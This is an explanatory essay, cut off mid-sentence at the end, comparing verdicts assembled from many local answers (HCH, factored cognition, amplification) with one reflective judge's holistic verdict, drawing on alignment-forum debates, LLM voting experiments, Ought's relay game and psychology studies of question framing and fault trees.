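# Whether Conclusions Assembled from Local Answers Match One Reflective Judge's Verdict

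## The two ways of reaching a verdict

People have two main ways to settle a question too large for one sitting. One person can think about the whole question for weeks or years, or many people can each answer a small piece of it, with a rule combining their answers into one conclusion. AI safety researchers took a particular interest in how the two compare, because several of their proposals for supervising capable AI systems use the second method in place of one careful person with a lot of time.

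In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the example of deciding where to buy a house. The buyer is open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and she cares about dozens of features of each neighbourhood, such as safety, things to do, walkability and price per square foot. With enough time, she would examine every neighbourhood herself and pick the best. Alternatively, she could divide the work among many copies of herself. One copy would check a single feature of a single neighbourhood, and another would combine the reports on that neighbourhood into an overall judgment. Further copies would compare neighbourhoods two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.

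An invented example shows the attraction of using copies. Checking 25 features in each of 25 neighbourhoods in each of 200 cities takes 125,000 inspections. At an hour per inspection and 2,000 working hours a year, the single buyer needs more than sixty years for the inspections alone. Working in parallel, the copies need one hour for the inspections, one for the overall judgments and thirteen one-hour rounds of comparison, for a total of fifteen hours.

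The copies reach a *decomposed verdict* by splitting a question into parts, answering each separately and combining the answers. The single buyer reaches a *holistic verdict* by considering everything together. The *reflective judge* is the one person whose holistic verdict, reached after long and careful thought, is the standard of comparison. Choosing her as the standard does not assume that she is right.

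The question asked first, "Where should I buy?", is the *root question*, and each copy's limited stretch of work is a *node* in the tree below it. The *aggregation rule* turns the local answers into one conclusion. Here it is partly a summary and partly a tournament, but it could be a majority vote, a weighted sum, or a policy of rejecting any neighbourhood that fails a single check. If the buyer listed the features she cares about, scored each on its own and added up the scores, she would be using a *rubric*. If she can walk down a street and reliably sense that she would be unhappy there, but can't say why, she is using *tacit judgment*. *Factored cognition* means doing a large piece of thinking through many small, mostly independent pieces of work. In *factored evaluation*, different people judge an argument by each assessing one step without seeing the rest.

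### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a formal definition of what a person would conclude after thinking a matter through. He started from the idea that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many related ones. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew, and the crew's competence depends on each member. Having the right answers to all the related questions would help a person answer the original one.

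So imagine a person who receives a question Q as a file on a computer and has a few days to write a file in reply. She can do whatever she likes in that time: run experiments, write programs, consult a friend. She can also call a function J, which takes any question and immediately returns an answer. Christiano writes R[Q|J] for the answer she ends up giving to Q when J is available to her. Everything else about her and her surroundings stays fixed, so that the same few days unfold again for each new question. Doing this for every possible question yields a new answering function, R[J], which one can think of as J after a round of reflection. J is her *considered judgment* when

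J = R[J],

that is, when a few days of thought, with J to consult, lead her to exactly the answers J already gives. Mathematicians call such a J a fixed point of the map from J to R[J].

If every answer has to be definite, there may be no such J. Suppose that on one question the person asks J what she will say, and then says the opposite. Whatever J answers is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) analyzes the same puzzle for a machine that can question an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The machine asks whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the only consistent oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. Similarly, if J says yes with probability p, the person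 says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities are equal only at p = 1/2.

If answers may be random, at least one fixed point always exists. Christiano gets this from Brouwer's theorem, which states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region into itself leaves some point where it was. He only cites the theorem, but the steps are easy to fill in. He caps questions and answers at one gigabyte each, so there are finitely many of both, and a randomized J is a finite list of probabilities. The set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex, and reflection maps each list to another. This map is continuous because the person has time for only finitely many calls to J, and the result depends continuously on the probabilities in each call. If J returns yes with probability q, the chance of a given final answer is q times its chance after a yes, plus 1 − q times its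 chance after a no, so a small change in q changes that chance only slightly.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same averaging step to prove that self-referring oracles of this kind exist. Fallenstein and colleagues first proved this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), using an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem. Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's, as *Bounded Oracle Induction* notes, so the two existence results are closely related.

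The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is a good answer. The coin-toss answer to the contrarian's question is stable but not wise. The theorem also allows many fixed points. Suppose that when the house buyer is asked whether a district is safe, she asks J whether it has a good name and copies the reply. When she is asked whether it has a good name, she asks J whether it is safe and copies that reply. Answering "yes" to both questions survives reflection, and so does answering "no" to both, even though her own thinking has contributed nothing to either result.

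This circularity cannot arise if every chain of questions ends in one the person can answer unaided, a property called well-foundedness. Christiano's example is chess. To decide whether white wins from a position with white to move, the person lists white's legal moves and asks J about the position after each. White wins if any of those positions is a win for white. When black is to move, white wins only if every legal move leads to a win for white. At checkmate, she can see the result without asking J. If J is right about the positions one move ahead, R[J] is right about the current one, so by induction considered judgment yields perfect chess. Draws need care because a game can loop, and a loop that nobody recognizes as a draw could have any value.

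No one has ever settled by contemplation whether white can force a win in chess from the opening position. Breaking the question into subquestions would give the correct answer, while even a lifetime of considering it as a whole would probably end in a guess. But the rules of chess determine both the subquestions and how to combine their answers. Christiano conceded that most questions do not break up so easily, and he gave "How could I best get to the moon?" as a messier example. He also saw a reason to distrust the definition itself. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and a wiser observer might say the same of an adult's. He hoped that adults differ in kind, because they know to ask questions such as how they should approach a problem.

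### Humans Consulting HCH

The better-known version of the idea comes from a short text of January 2016, which Christiano republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In this thought experiment, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called the whole process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

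HCH is again a fixed point, since adding one more Hugh on top changes nothing. Evan Hubinger describes it that way in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In one of the proposals, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. If the training worked perfectly and went on indefinitely, the model would eventually behave like HCH, which Hubinger pictures as "a massive tree of humans consulting each other".

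In the comments on the 2018 text, Richard Kennaway asked how the tree ever finishes. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some policies fail. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. Other policies succeed, such as answering the questions he can and splitting the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it with three lemmas and send each lemma down to a copy, who may need further lemmas. The copies send back proofs, disproofs or admissions of failure. Because copies communicate only up and down the tree, they might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times in different branches.

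Kennaway replied that if Hugh may pass down only questions smaller than his own, the tree just gives the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. He meant this as a criticism, but he was crediting the tree with more than its defenders usually claim, because he assumed that nothing is lost when Hugh splits the question.

There is also no single HCH to compare with the reflective judge. As the commenter Rafael Harth pointed out, the definition doesn't specify which human it uses or how long each copy gets to think, and the verdict may change with either. Circular questions cause the same trouble as before. Christiano accepted that when questions keep leading to further questions without end, there is a class of solutions, and that ruling out a bad one takes work.

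He considered HCH, for the time being, "our best way to precisely specify" a human's enlightened judgment, though he thought it had plenty of problems. In another version of the text, also titled *Humans Consulting HCH*, he called it "a pretty problematic model". Some of his doubts concerned the versions that someone might actually build, in which a prediction algorithm or a market replaces the perfect copies. He did not know whether these would be as capable as the underlying algorithm or market, or whether they would still reflect the person's judgment. He suspected that these two aims conflict, since a more guarded Hugh gets less done, but what he does is more likely to be what he would want.

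In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi suggested three ways to treat this definition: as a philosophical abstraction that should fit people's intuitions about enlightened judgment, as an intermediate step towards a practical design, and as a model of computation with a human at each step. The equation J = R[J] comes close to expressing one such intuition, that an enlightened judgment should not change unless new information arrives. He argued that the definition cannot be an explanation of something already observed, because there are no considered judgments in the world to check it against. Shimi also compared HCH with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an older ideal that defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. Coherent Extrapolated Volition has the desired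 qualities by definition but comes with no method, while HCH comes with a method but still needs an argument that it has those qualities.

His point about missing observations applies to the reflective judge too. Nobody has recorded a person thinking about a house for sixty years without distraction, so experiments have to use stand-ins, such as an expert or a reader who sees the whole text when others see only a paragraph.

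### The exchange of 2021

HCH is often described as a person thinking for a very long time. That description was directly challenged in the comments on Cotra's post about getting AI models to perform better than the people who supervise them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, and whose lawyer does not know what the owner wants. Rohin Shah replied that the person giving feedback could be given a long time to think. He said an owner who spent a year studying the relevant law might do as well as one who was already an expert. This is impractical in ordinary life, he said, but a procedure that approximates HCH might manage it.

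Wentworth objected that such a procedure adds people but doesn't give any one person more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. The restated hope was that 2^100 copies of the owner (about 10^30 people) could draft a contract at least as well as the expert owner. Wentworth then asked where anyone had got the idea that HCH yields the benefits of one human thinking for a long time, since he saw no reason to expect it. HCH seemed to him more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which the total time spent thinking is large but nobody thinks for long.

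Cotra answered with the example of the house. Wentworth replied that this example assumes that problems factor, meaning that they can be divided into pieces that people can handle separately. Cotra agreed, and added that for her purposes one problem in particular has to factor, which is judging how good an AI system's proposed action is. She used "a human thinking a long time" as shorthand for what HCH is supposed to do, and said there was no guarantee that HCH would do it.

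Christiano confirmed that the comparison was what he had in mind, if all goes well, and said that nobody knows whether it will. He also said it is unclear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one attempt to make the phrase precise. People tend to presume that the long thinker keeps her original aims, but this is not guaranteed for a tree or, he noted, for a person who really lived for 10,000 years.

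Shimi traced the idea back to Christiano's earlier definition, which involves a few days of thought and a function J, and left open whether the claim is true. Shah said the claim need not be literally true, because the argument for safety needs only that a large team of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert. Shah considered the long-thinking person mostly an aid to intuition. Wentworth found "as capable as an expert" more sensible. He had been misled by the suggestion that the tree and the long thinker share a structure, which they do not.

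Much of this disagreement comes from how people define "enlightened judgment." If the term means HCH's verdict, the two verdicts cannot differ, and there is nothing to investigate. The comparison is meaningful only if the reflective judge is a separate person who could, in principle, reject the tree's answer.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that a tree can replace the judge may mean that it gives the same verdict, an equally good one, or one good enough to act on. For the house buyer, this would mean that the tree picks the same house, a different house that is just as good for her, or a house she can sensibly buy.

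Agreement on the same house would not show that the house is good, because the copies share the buyer's blind spots. If she never thinks about flooding, neither do they, and both methods may choose the same street by the river. The claim that the tree's verdict is as good as hers allows the two verdicts to differ. Testing it requires a measure other than the buyer's opinion on the day, such as how content she is five years after moving in. Shah defended a claim close to this one, but with an expert in the judge's place.

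Whether a verdict is good enough to act on depends on the stakes and the alternatives. A buyer with a month to decide cannot get the sixty-year verdict, so a somewhat worse one may serve her well. But when a mistake would be grave and permanent, even a tree that matches the judge exactly may fall short, because the judge's own best judgment would too. Cotra's use of HCH depends on its verdicts being good enough to act on, since a supervisor has to decide whether to let an AI system's proposed action go ahead.

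Wentworth's observation that nobody in the tree thinks for long bears mainly on the claim that the tree and the judge reach identical verdicts. It is a reason to expect them to disagree on some questions, but it doesn't show which would choose the better house when they do.

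## Whether many short thinkers can reproduce one long thinker

A long line of thought can be divided among many people, which is a good reply to Wentworth's observation that nobody in the tree thinks for long. If each person writes down how far the thinking has got and hands the notes to the next, the chain can go on for any length of time. Christiano has made this point about long computations. A program that runs for a year passes through a series of states, each depending only on the one before. To find its state after a million steps, a person can ask someone else for the state after 999,999 steps and carry out the last step herself. The person she asks can do the same, and so on back to the start.

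Suppose the reflective judge thinks for N days, and let s(t) be her state of mind after day t. A node who receives complete notes on s(t) can do the next day's thinking and write complete notes on s(t + 1) for the next node. By induction, the last node in the chain reaches the judge's verdict, although no node has worked for more than a day.

This argument assumes that everything in the judge's state that affects her verdict can fit into notes that one node can write and the next can read, with enough of the day left for new thinking. That is trivially true of a small computer program, whose state is already a short file. It is a demanding assumption for a person, whose state is a brain that has changed in many ways since she began. Each copy could start from the exact brain state in which the previous copy stopped, but the series of copies would then be one long thinker who takes breaks.

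The handovers also have to be accurate. If each has a 1% chance of losing something essential, and nobody recovers it, the line of thought is more likely than not to be broken after 69 handovers, or about ten weeks at one handover a day.

### Puzzles with a million steps

Language models allow a clean test of long chains, because each call can start with no memory of the calls before it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution in one go usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

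Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move of a 20-disk puzzle. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The chain completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

It did so with the help of voting. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them led every other by k votes, with k set to 3. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that p is above one half, that errors are independent, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

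p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The chance of getting every move right is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. If p is 0.99, the chain solves the 20-disk puzzle about 34% of the time with k = 3, and about 99% of the time with k = 4. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, so longer chains need little extra voting per move. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these are often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

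In this case the short thinkers did far better than the long one, but the puzzle satisfies the premise by design. The position of 20 disks fits on one line, contains everything about the past that matters, and never gets longer. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, because they wanted to test whether models can execute a plan, not whether they can find one. Each move had a known right answer. A person deciding where to live has no such strategy or known answers, and her notes keep growing.

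A chain of single steps can fail even on puzzles of this kind. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models were again given the strategy. With one move per call and voting on each move, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of attempts at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. It almost never made a mistake on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and on those, adding votes made the wrong move more certain to win. Length was not the main problem, since GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96% of attempts at n = 16 but none at n = 15, where it faced moves it consistently got wrong.

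Pushkin and Abbé then had the system look further ahead when votes on a move disagreed. Calls starting from the current position and the one before it each predicted eight moves, and the system voted on what these predictions implied for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect if it is still predicting moves in the same call.

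Both findings bear on HCH. Different language models tended to stumble on different moves, but HCH's nodes are all copies of one person, so if she usually gets a certain question wrong, a thousand copies voting on it will get it wrong too. The length of each node's turn also matters, even when the total amount of thinking stays the same, because a thinker can discover her mistake only if she keeps thinking after making it instead of handing over.

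### Programmers in relay

People have also tried handing on their state, with much less success. Between September and November 2018, Ought, a non-profit research group working on factored cognition, ran a relay game suggested by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the design in *Solving math problems by relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematics and a working program. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had not yet seen this work, took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone reached the right answer, which the website could confirm.

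The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The low success rate may partly reflect a lack of working time, since the volunteers put in only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had five players or fewer. Even if relaying only doubled the time a problem takes, many of the 40 would have run out of players before being solved. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relaying is probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but they did not run a rigorous comparison.

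Short turns make a relay inefficient because each player spends part of the turn reading and writing notes. Suppose a problem takes one person 45 minutes, and each relay player has ten minutes but loses c of them to notes. The relay then needs at least 45/(10 − c) players. That is six players if c is 2, and 23 if c is 8. If c is 10, the relay never finishes, however many players it has, because notes take up every turn.

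Some players reached that point. One of them, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's account, remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything previous players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few took the full ten minutes to read. This player made the most progress when someone had already separated out a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 players spent a total of almost seven hours on one problem. A single wrong line of code survived to the end, probably because nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find it.

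In a 2022 post he labelled a deliberately one-sided rant, Wentworth cited the relay as evidence that people are bad at dividing up problems. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, that players kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If so, some of the successes came from one fast thinker, and the relay helped mainly by giving different people a turn until that person got one. But Goldhaber and Evans describe a problem called Prize Strings, where players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

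Shah replied that he had expected poor results and still thought HCH might work. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one hard problem would take more than fifty times as long to solve by relay. By the arithmetic above, that means losing at least 9.8 of every ten minutes. If the problem took one person five hours, it would take 1,500 players. He found a 45-minute problem "much more doable", though he thought the fifth player might solve it and ignore the first four. Wentworth congratulated him on the prediction, but most of Ought's problems were closer to the 45-minute kind. Shah had been more hopeful about those, and quite uncertain.

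The relay was also a poor imitation of HCH. The players were strangers with different habits, whereas HCH uses copies of one person who could have practised a method of taking notes. The players worked one after another, and each had to understand much of the problem. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that arranges the work in a tree, where each person sees only one subtask. The relay's results mostly concern the difficulty of reading someone else's notes, which a better method could reduce.

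### What long reflection changes in a person

Better notes will not help if some of the changes in the judge can't be written down. Suppose the house buyer really did spend sixty years looking at neighbourhoods. What would she have at the end that a copy reading her files would lack?

Her memories of particular streets are the easiest part to pass on. She can write most of them down, and a copy may find a fact in the files faster than she would recall it. But the copy has to know what to look for. After thousands of visits, the buyer would notice that a street was oddly quiet for a weekday and wonder why. She would be drawing on many memories at once, most of which she would never have thought worth recording.

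Skill is harder to pass on. Shlegeris gave the example of translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French, in ten-minute turns and without translation software. He thought it likely that no number of copies of him could do this well. They could look up every word and rule, but none would know what sounds natural in French, which takes years to learn. He acknowledged that the example is slightly unfair, since the task would also take him a long time alone. But a single long thinker could spend that time learning French.

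A node who lacks a skill can make up for it by asking another node. For example, if she cannot differentiate a function, she can send it to a node who spends the day working it out from a textbook. This works only if she can tell that she needs differentiation, because otherwise she won't ask for it.

Notes can describe a feeling without producing it. Suppose the buyer starts out angry with the town where she grew up, and after ten years the anger is gone. A copy can read in the notes that the anger will pass. She may accept this and try to judge the town as she would when calm, much as people try to allow for being hungry or tired. But she is still angry, so she has to guess what her calmer self would say. If the verdict depends on how the town would strike that later self, she could guess wrong.

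Even written ideas can be hard for others to take up. One participant in the debate about HCH said that other people could not get Michael Faraday's insights into electromagnetism from his notes until James Clerk Maxwell put them into neat mathematical form. This example suggests that a thinker's knowledge may eventually be passed on, but only after someone else has done a lot of work on it. Passing on too much can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment in which people in a chain took turns improving a tool, with limits on what each could tell the next. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers speculated that the theory discouraged people from experimenting.

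### A tree of 1.1 billion people

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it asked what HCH could do with limited resources. He proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. He wanted to know the hardest problem such a tree could solve.

The top level has one person, the next has ten, and the tenth has a billion, for a total of 1,111,111,111 people. Each person thinks for only one day, but together they do about 3 million person-years of thinking. If everyone sends out all ten questions at once, the tree finishes within ten days.

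The tree can also work as a relay. A person can ask her questions one at a time and use the answer to the first in the second, with no time passing for her while she waits. If everyone did this, the whole tree would form one line of thought, 3 million years long. So the tree's structure does not rule out long sequential thinking, and how well it works again depends on how much of the thinking gets through each handover.

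Very little of what people write at the lowest level reaches the top. If every report is five pages long, the billion people on the lowest level write 5 billion pages, and the person at the top reads 50. The rest is lost unless it makes it through nine rounds of summarizing. One remedy is to let people use pointers, which are short references to long documents. Somebody can then pass a document to another person and ask a question about it without reading it herself.

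Christiano guessed that such a tree, at least with pointers, was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity. He added that this depends on the person and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it objected that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. He asked how Christiano had arrived at the guess and what a typical day would look like at each level of the tree, but the thread contains no answer.

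The work at the lowest levels is easy to imagine. Somebody who has never seen calculus could spend a day learning what a derivative is and then check one line of a calculation. The work at the top is harder to imagine. Even if we set aside where the new ideas would come from and suppose that people at lower levels have worked out the whole theory correctly, the person at the top still begins the day without calculus. By evening she has to understand ten reports about curved spacetime well enough to combine them into an answer. She could ask others whether the reports are sound and pass on what they tell her, but then she would be taking the answer on trust, whereas a physicist who had studied for ten years could see for herself why it was right.

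Another reason to doubt the figure of 3 million person-years is that a team's speed may not grow in proportion to its size. One commenter, who had worked on a handful of mostly programming projects with between one and a hundred people, guessed that it grows with the square root of the team's size. Nobody has tested this on a billion people. If the guess holds, a day's work by the whole tree would be worth about 33,000 days of one person's work. That is 91 years, or one long life, which is about what people usually have in mind when they compare the tree to a long thinker.

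### Training the workers beforehand

Cousin_it's objection assumes that people start the day without the skills they need. William Saunders, another alignment researcher, argued that HCH doesn't have to consist of such people, and described three ways to picture it. In the first, a worker named Bob, hired through an online marketplace, gets a question, thinks briefly, and sends out subquestions as he sees fit. In the second, Bob is replaced by a list, written by a team led by Alice, of 100 million possible questions and, for each, the subquestions to ask and a short program for combining the answers. In the third, Alice's team has written a manual on how to divide up questions, and Bob has studied it carefully before he starts.

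Bob then resembles a trained translator. Nobody could list the German translation of every ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to produce any of them on request. Saunders was mainly concerned with safety and thought that if anything kept a very large tree safe, it would be the care Alice's team had put into the design. But training also eases the limit of one day per person, because Bob no longer has to spend that day becoming competent.

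It does so by moving the long thinking to an earlier stage. Alice's team has spent years on the manual, and Bob has spent a long time learning it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about alignment, objected that researchers would then have to find and solve the critical problems of reasoning in advance. Part of HCH's appeal had been that they wouldn't need to. Saunders partly agreed, though he thought Bob could still catch some mistakes that a table of rules would miss. This makes it difficult to use the tree in place of the reflective judge, because good answers may depend on a manual that only someone who has already reflected for years could write.

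### Whether HCH is a bureaucracy

Wentworth argues more broadly that the world is already full of organizations in which many people each do a small part of the thinking, and that they do it badly. In his experience most people in bureaucracies mean well, so he blames two difficulties other than selfishness. It is hard to find a good way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before, and a manager who knows little about a subject can't tell which of her subordinates has answered well. Putting copies of one person in every post fixes neither. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some work very well, but an alignment plan built on HCH has to divide nearly every problem it meets, and one failure might be enough to ruin it.

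Wei Dai thought the comparison unfair because economic theories of inefficient organizations almost always assume that their members want different things. If everyone shares the same goals, he argued, most of the inefficiency in these models disappears. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups where about twenty people were all basically on the same side and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a group house early in the pandemic, where the residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about risk. They stopped negotiating when each resident began to pay the house a set price for every unit of risk they took. Being honest with each other hadn't been enough for them to work out how much one person's choices burdened the others.

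Shah gave other reasons why HCH might do better than an office. Identical copies have less to be political about. Someone can also work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted the second reason, and said that it should then be central to the proposal and that people should test it. Shah added that HCH could be vastly larger than any real organization, but this didn't persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Wentworth also worried that persuasive messages would spread up the tree whether or not they were true. He and Shah agreed that a small team of copies would do better than one person. An engineer in the same discussion had seen this with teams of ten, whose members constantly explained things to each other until they all understood much of the project. He was sure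 the project would collapse if a hundred people with a tenth of the time each replaced them.

Evidence from offices seems strong that dividing work wastes effort, but weaker that this waste would make HCH fail. A company that wastes nine-tenths of its effort will probably go bankrupt, but HCH has no wages to pay. One commenter who defended HCH against Wentworth noted that it could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Wentworth answered that this doesn't help if the people in charge don't know what to check.

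The same defender conceded that long reflection, in which a person spends years working out what she values, seems to be one of the tasks least suited to HCH, unless each person gets much more than a day. Long reflection appears to require people to change significantly. In HCH the notes can change freely, but every reader starts from the same state, and the person at the top judges the final answer after only a day of thinking. If the long thinker would accept a conclusion only after years of getting used to it, the tree might find that conclusion and the person at the top might reject it. But she would also reject some conclusions that the long thinker had merely drifted into as her aims changed, and in those cases the person who has had only a day is the safer judge.

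## How the root question and its division shape the answer

The person at the top of the tree does her most influential work before anyone else answers. The wording of the root question she receives, the subquestions she sends down, and anything she overlooks can each decide the verdict, even if everyone below her does their job well.

### One question in four wordings

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor on how deadly people think various illnesses are. One group estimated how many people die out of every 100,000 who fall ill. A second group learned how many people had fallen ill and estimated how many of them died. A third estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. A fourth learned how many people had died and estimated how many had survived.

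All four questions ask for the same death rate, so the answers should agree once they are converted to deaths per 100,000. For heart attacks, the average answers were about 13,000, 3,700, 130 and 27,500, while the true figure was 16,250. The wording could even change which of two diseases appeared deadlier. Mumps was deadlier than influenza, but influenza came out deadlier in three of the wordings and far less deadly in the second.

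Unlike these wordings, different wordings of a root question about what to do often have different correct answers. For example, "Which of these two designs is better?" treats the designs equally, while "Is the new design good enough to replace the one we approved?" puts the burden of proof on the new one. A tree that answers the second question correctly may therefore give the wrong answer to the first.

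### The same answers, divided twice

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. In the training they propose, a model learns to imitate a person who can ask copies of that model for help. The person might ask several copies to compare the designs' usefulness and total cost, and to search for risks. Each task divides further. Usefulness depends on which riders each design serves badly, how many people will use it, and how long they will wait. Cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption, and somebody has to decide how to weigh a cost today against one decades away. Combining the answers then requires value judgments, such as how much risk to accept.

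Now suppose the city has three districts, and one node has compared the designs on each topic in each district. The nine invented answers below name the better design.

| | Centre | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | A | A | B |
| Cost | A | B | A |
| Risk | B | B | B |

The tree combines the local answers in two stages, and at each stage the design with more wins advances. The same local answers can produce different verdicts, depending on how the person at the top divides the question. If she divides it by topic, A wins on usefulness and cost, so the verdict is A. If she divides it by district, A wins only in the centre, so the verdict is B.

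Majority rule causes part of the problem because it ignores the margin of each win. If the nodes report margins, and the person at the top fixes a weight for each of the nine answers and adds them up, the grouping doesn't affect the result. But she may well assign weights to branches instead. Suppose she weights all branches equally, and A is ahead by 4 points on usefulness, behind by 2 on construction cost and by 3 on running cost, and level on risk. If cost is one branch, scored as the average of its two parts, A wins by 1.5 points. If construction and running costs are separate branches, A loses by 1. Splitting the branch doubles the weight of cost, although nobody decided that cost matters more.

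For some questions, any valid division gives the same answer, so the choice affects only the amount of work. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the model learned to predict where an item ends up after a fixed reshuffling of 64 items is repeated many times. Six reshuffles can be divided into three and three, or two and four, and the item ends up in the same place. But a program written for each task did the dividing, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can divide messy real-world questions.

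The only outside check they describe for the transit system is to wait about ten years and see how it performs. Without such a check, they suggest, people can use the division to define the task. On that view, the person who divides by district has chosen a different meaning of "better" rather than made a mistake about which design is better. They expect the trained model to drop the division eventually and say it may learn to treat the problem as a whole, but it would still be imitating verdicts that a division produced. The reflective judge gives people a standard by which one division could be worse than another.

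Christiano and colleagues don't require the division of a question to be efficient, only that the answers to the subquestions help at all. But those answers may not help. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, an empirical comparison of direct judgments with conclusions assembled from fragments, warns that dogmatic division at the expense of simplicity may produce worse conclusions than unaided judgment.

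### Branches that nobody draws

If the person dividing the root question forgets a consideration, careful work on the others won't recover it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice such gaps. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems".

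College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch of a tree. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three named branches removed, and the instructions warned them that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. If the students who saw the shortened tree had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues give the results, shown here as the percentage of delays assigned to "all other problems".

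| Group and missing branches | Full tree | Pruned tree | Pruned tree, with full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. The difference is uncertain because there were just 29 mechanics. But it fits the later finding in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not fully adjust for missing branches.

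The right-hand column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from records of why cars fail, and those people may have been wrong too. The experiment therefore shows that two diagrams of the same problem lead to incompatible beliefs, but not which beliefs are closer to the truth. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

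Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which causes belong under "other", and that people trust the diagram to be complete. Each calls for a different remedy. If causes don't come to mind, the person at the top could ask a hundred copies to list reasons a car won't start, since copies with the same knowledge may still remember different things. If the problem is trust, longer lists could make it worse, particularly when the reader knows that her own copies wrote them. The students already had a line for everything else and made little use of it, so adding an "anything else?" question to the tree is probably not enough.

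The missing consideration can also be a connection between branches. Slovic and colleagues mention the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Analysts using a tree with one branch per cooling system could have examined each system thoroughly without asking what the five had in common.

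### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Adding branches can distort a verdict too. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description H has a level of support, s(H), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that H is true, and not the alternative A, is

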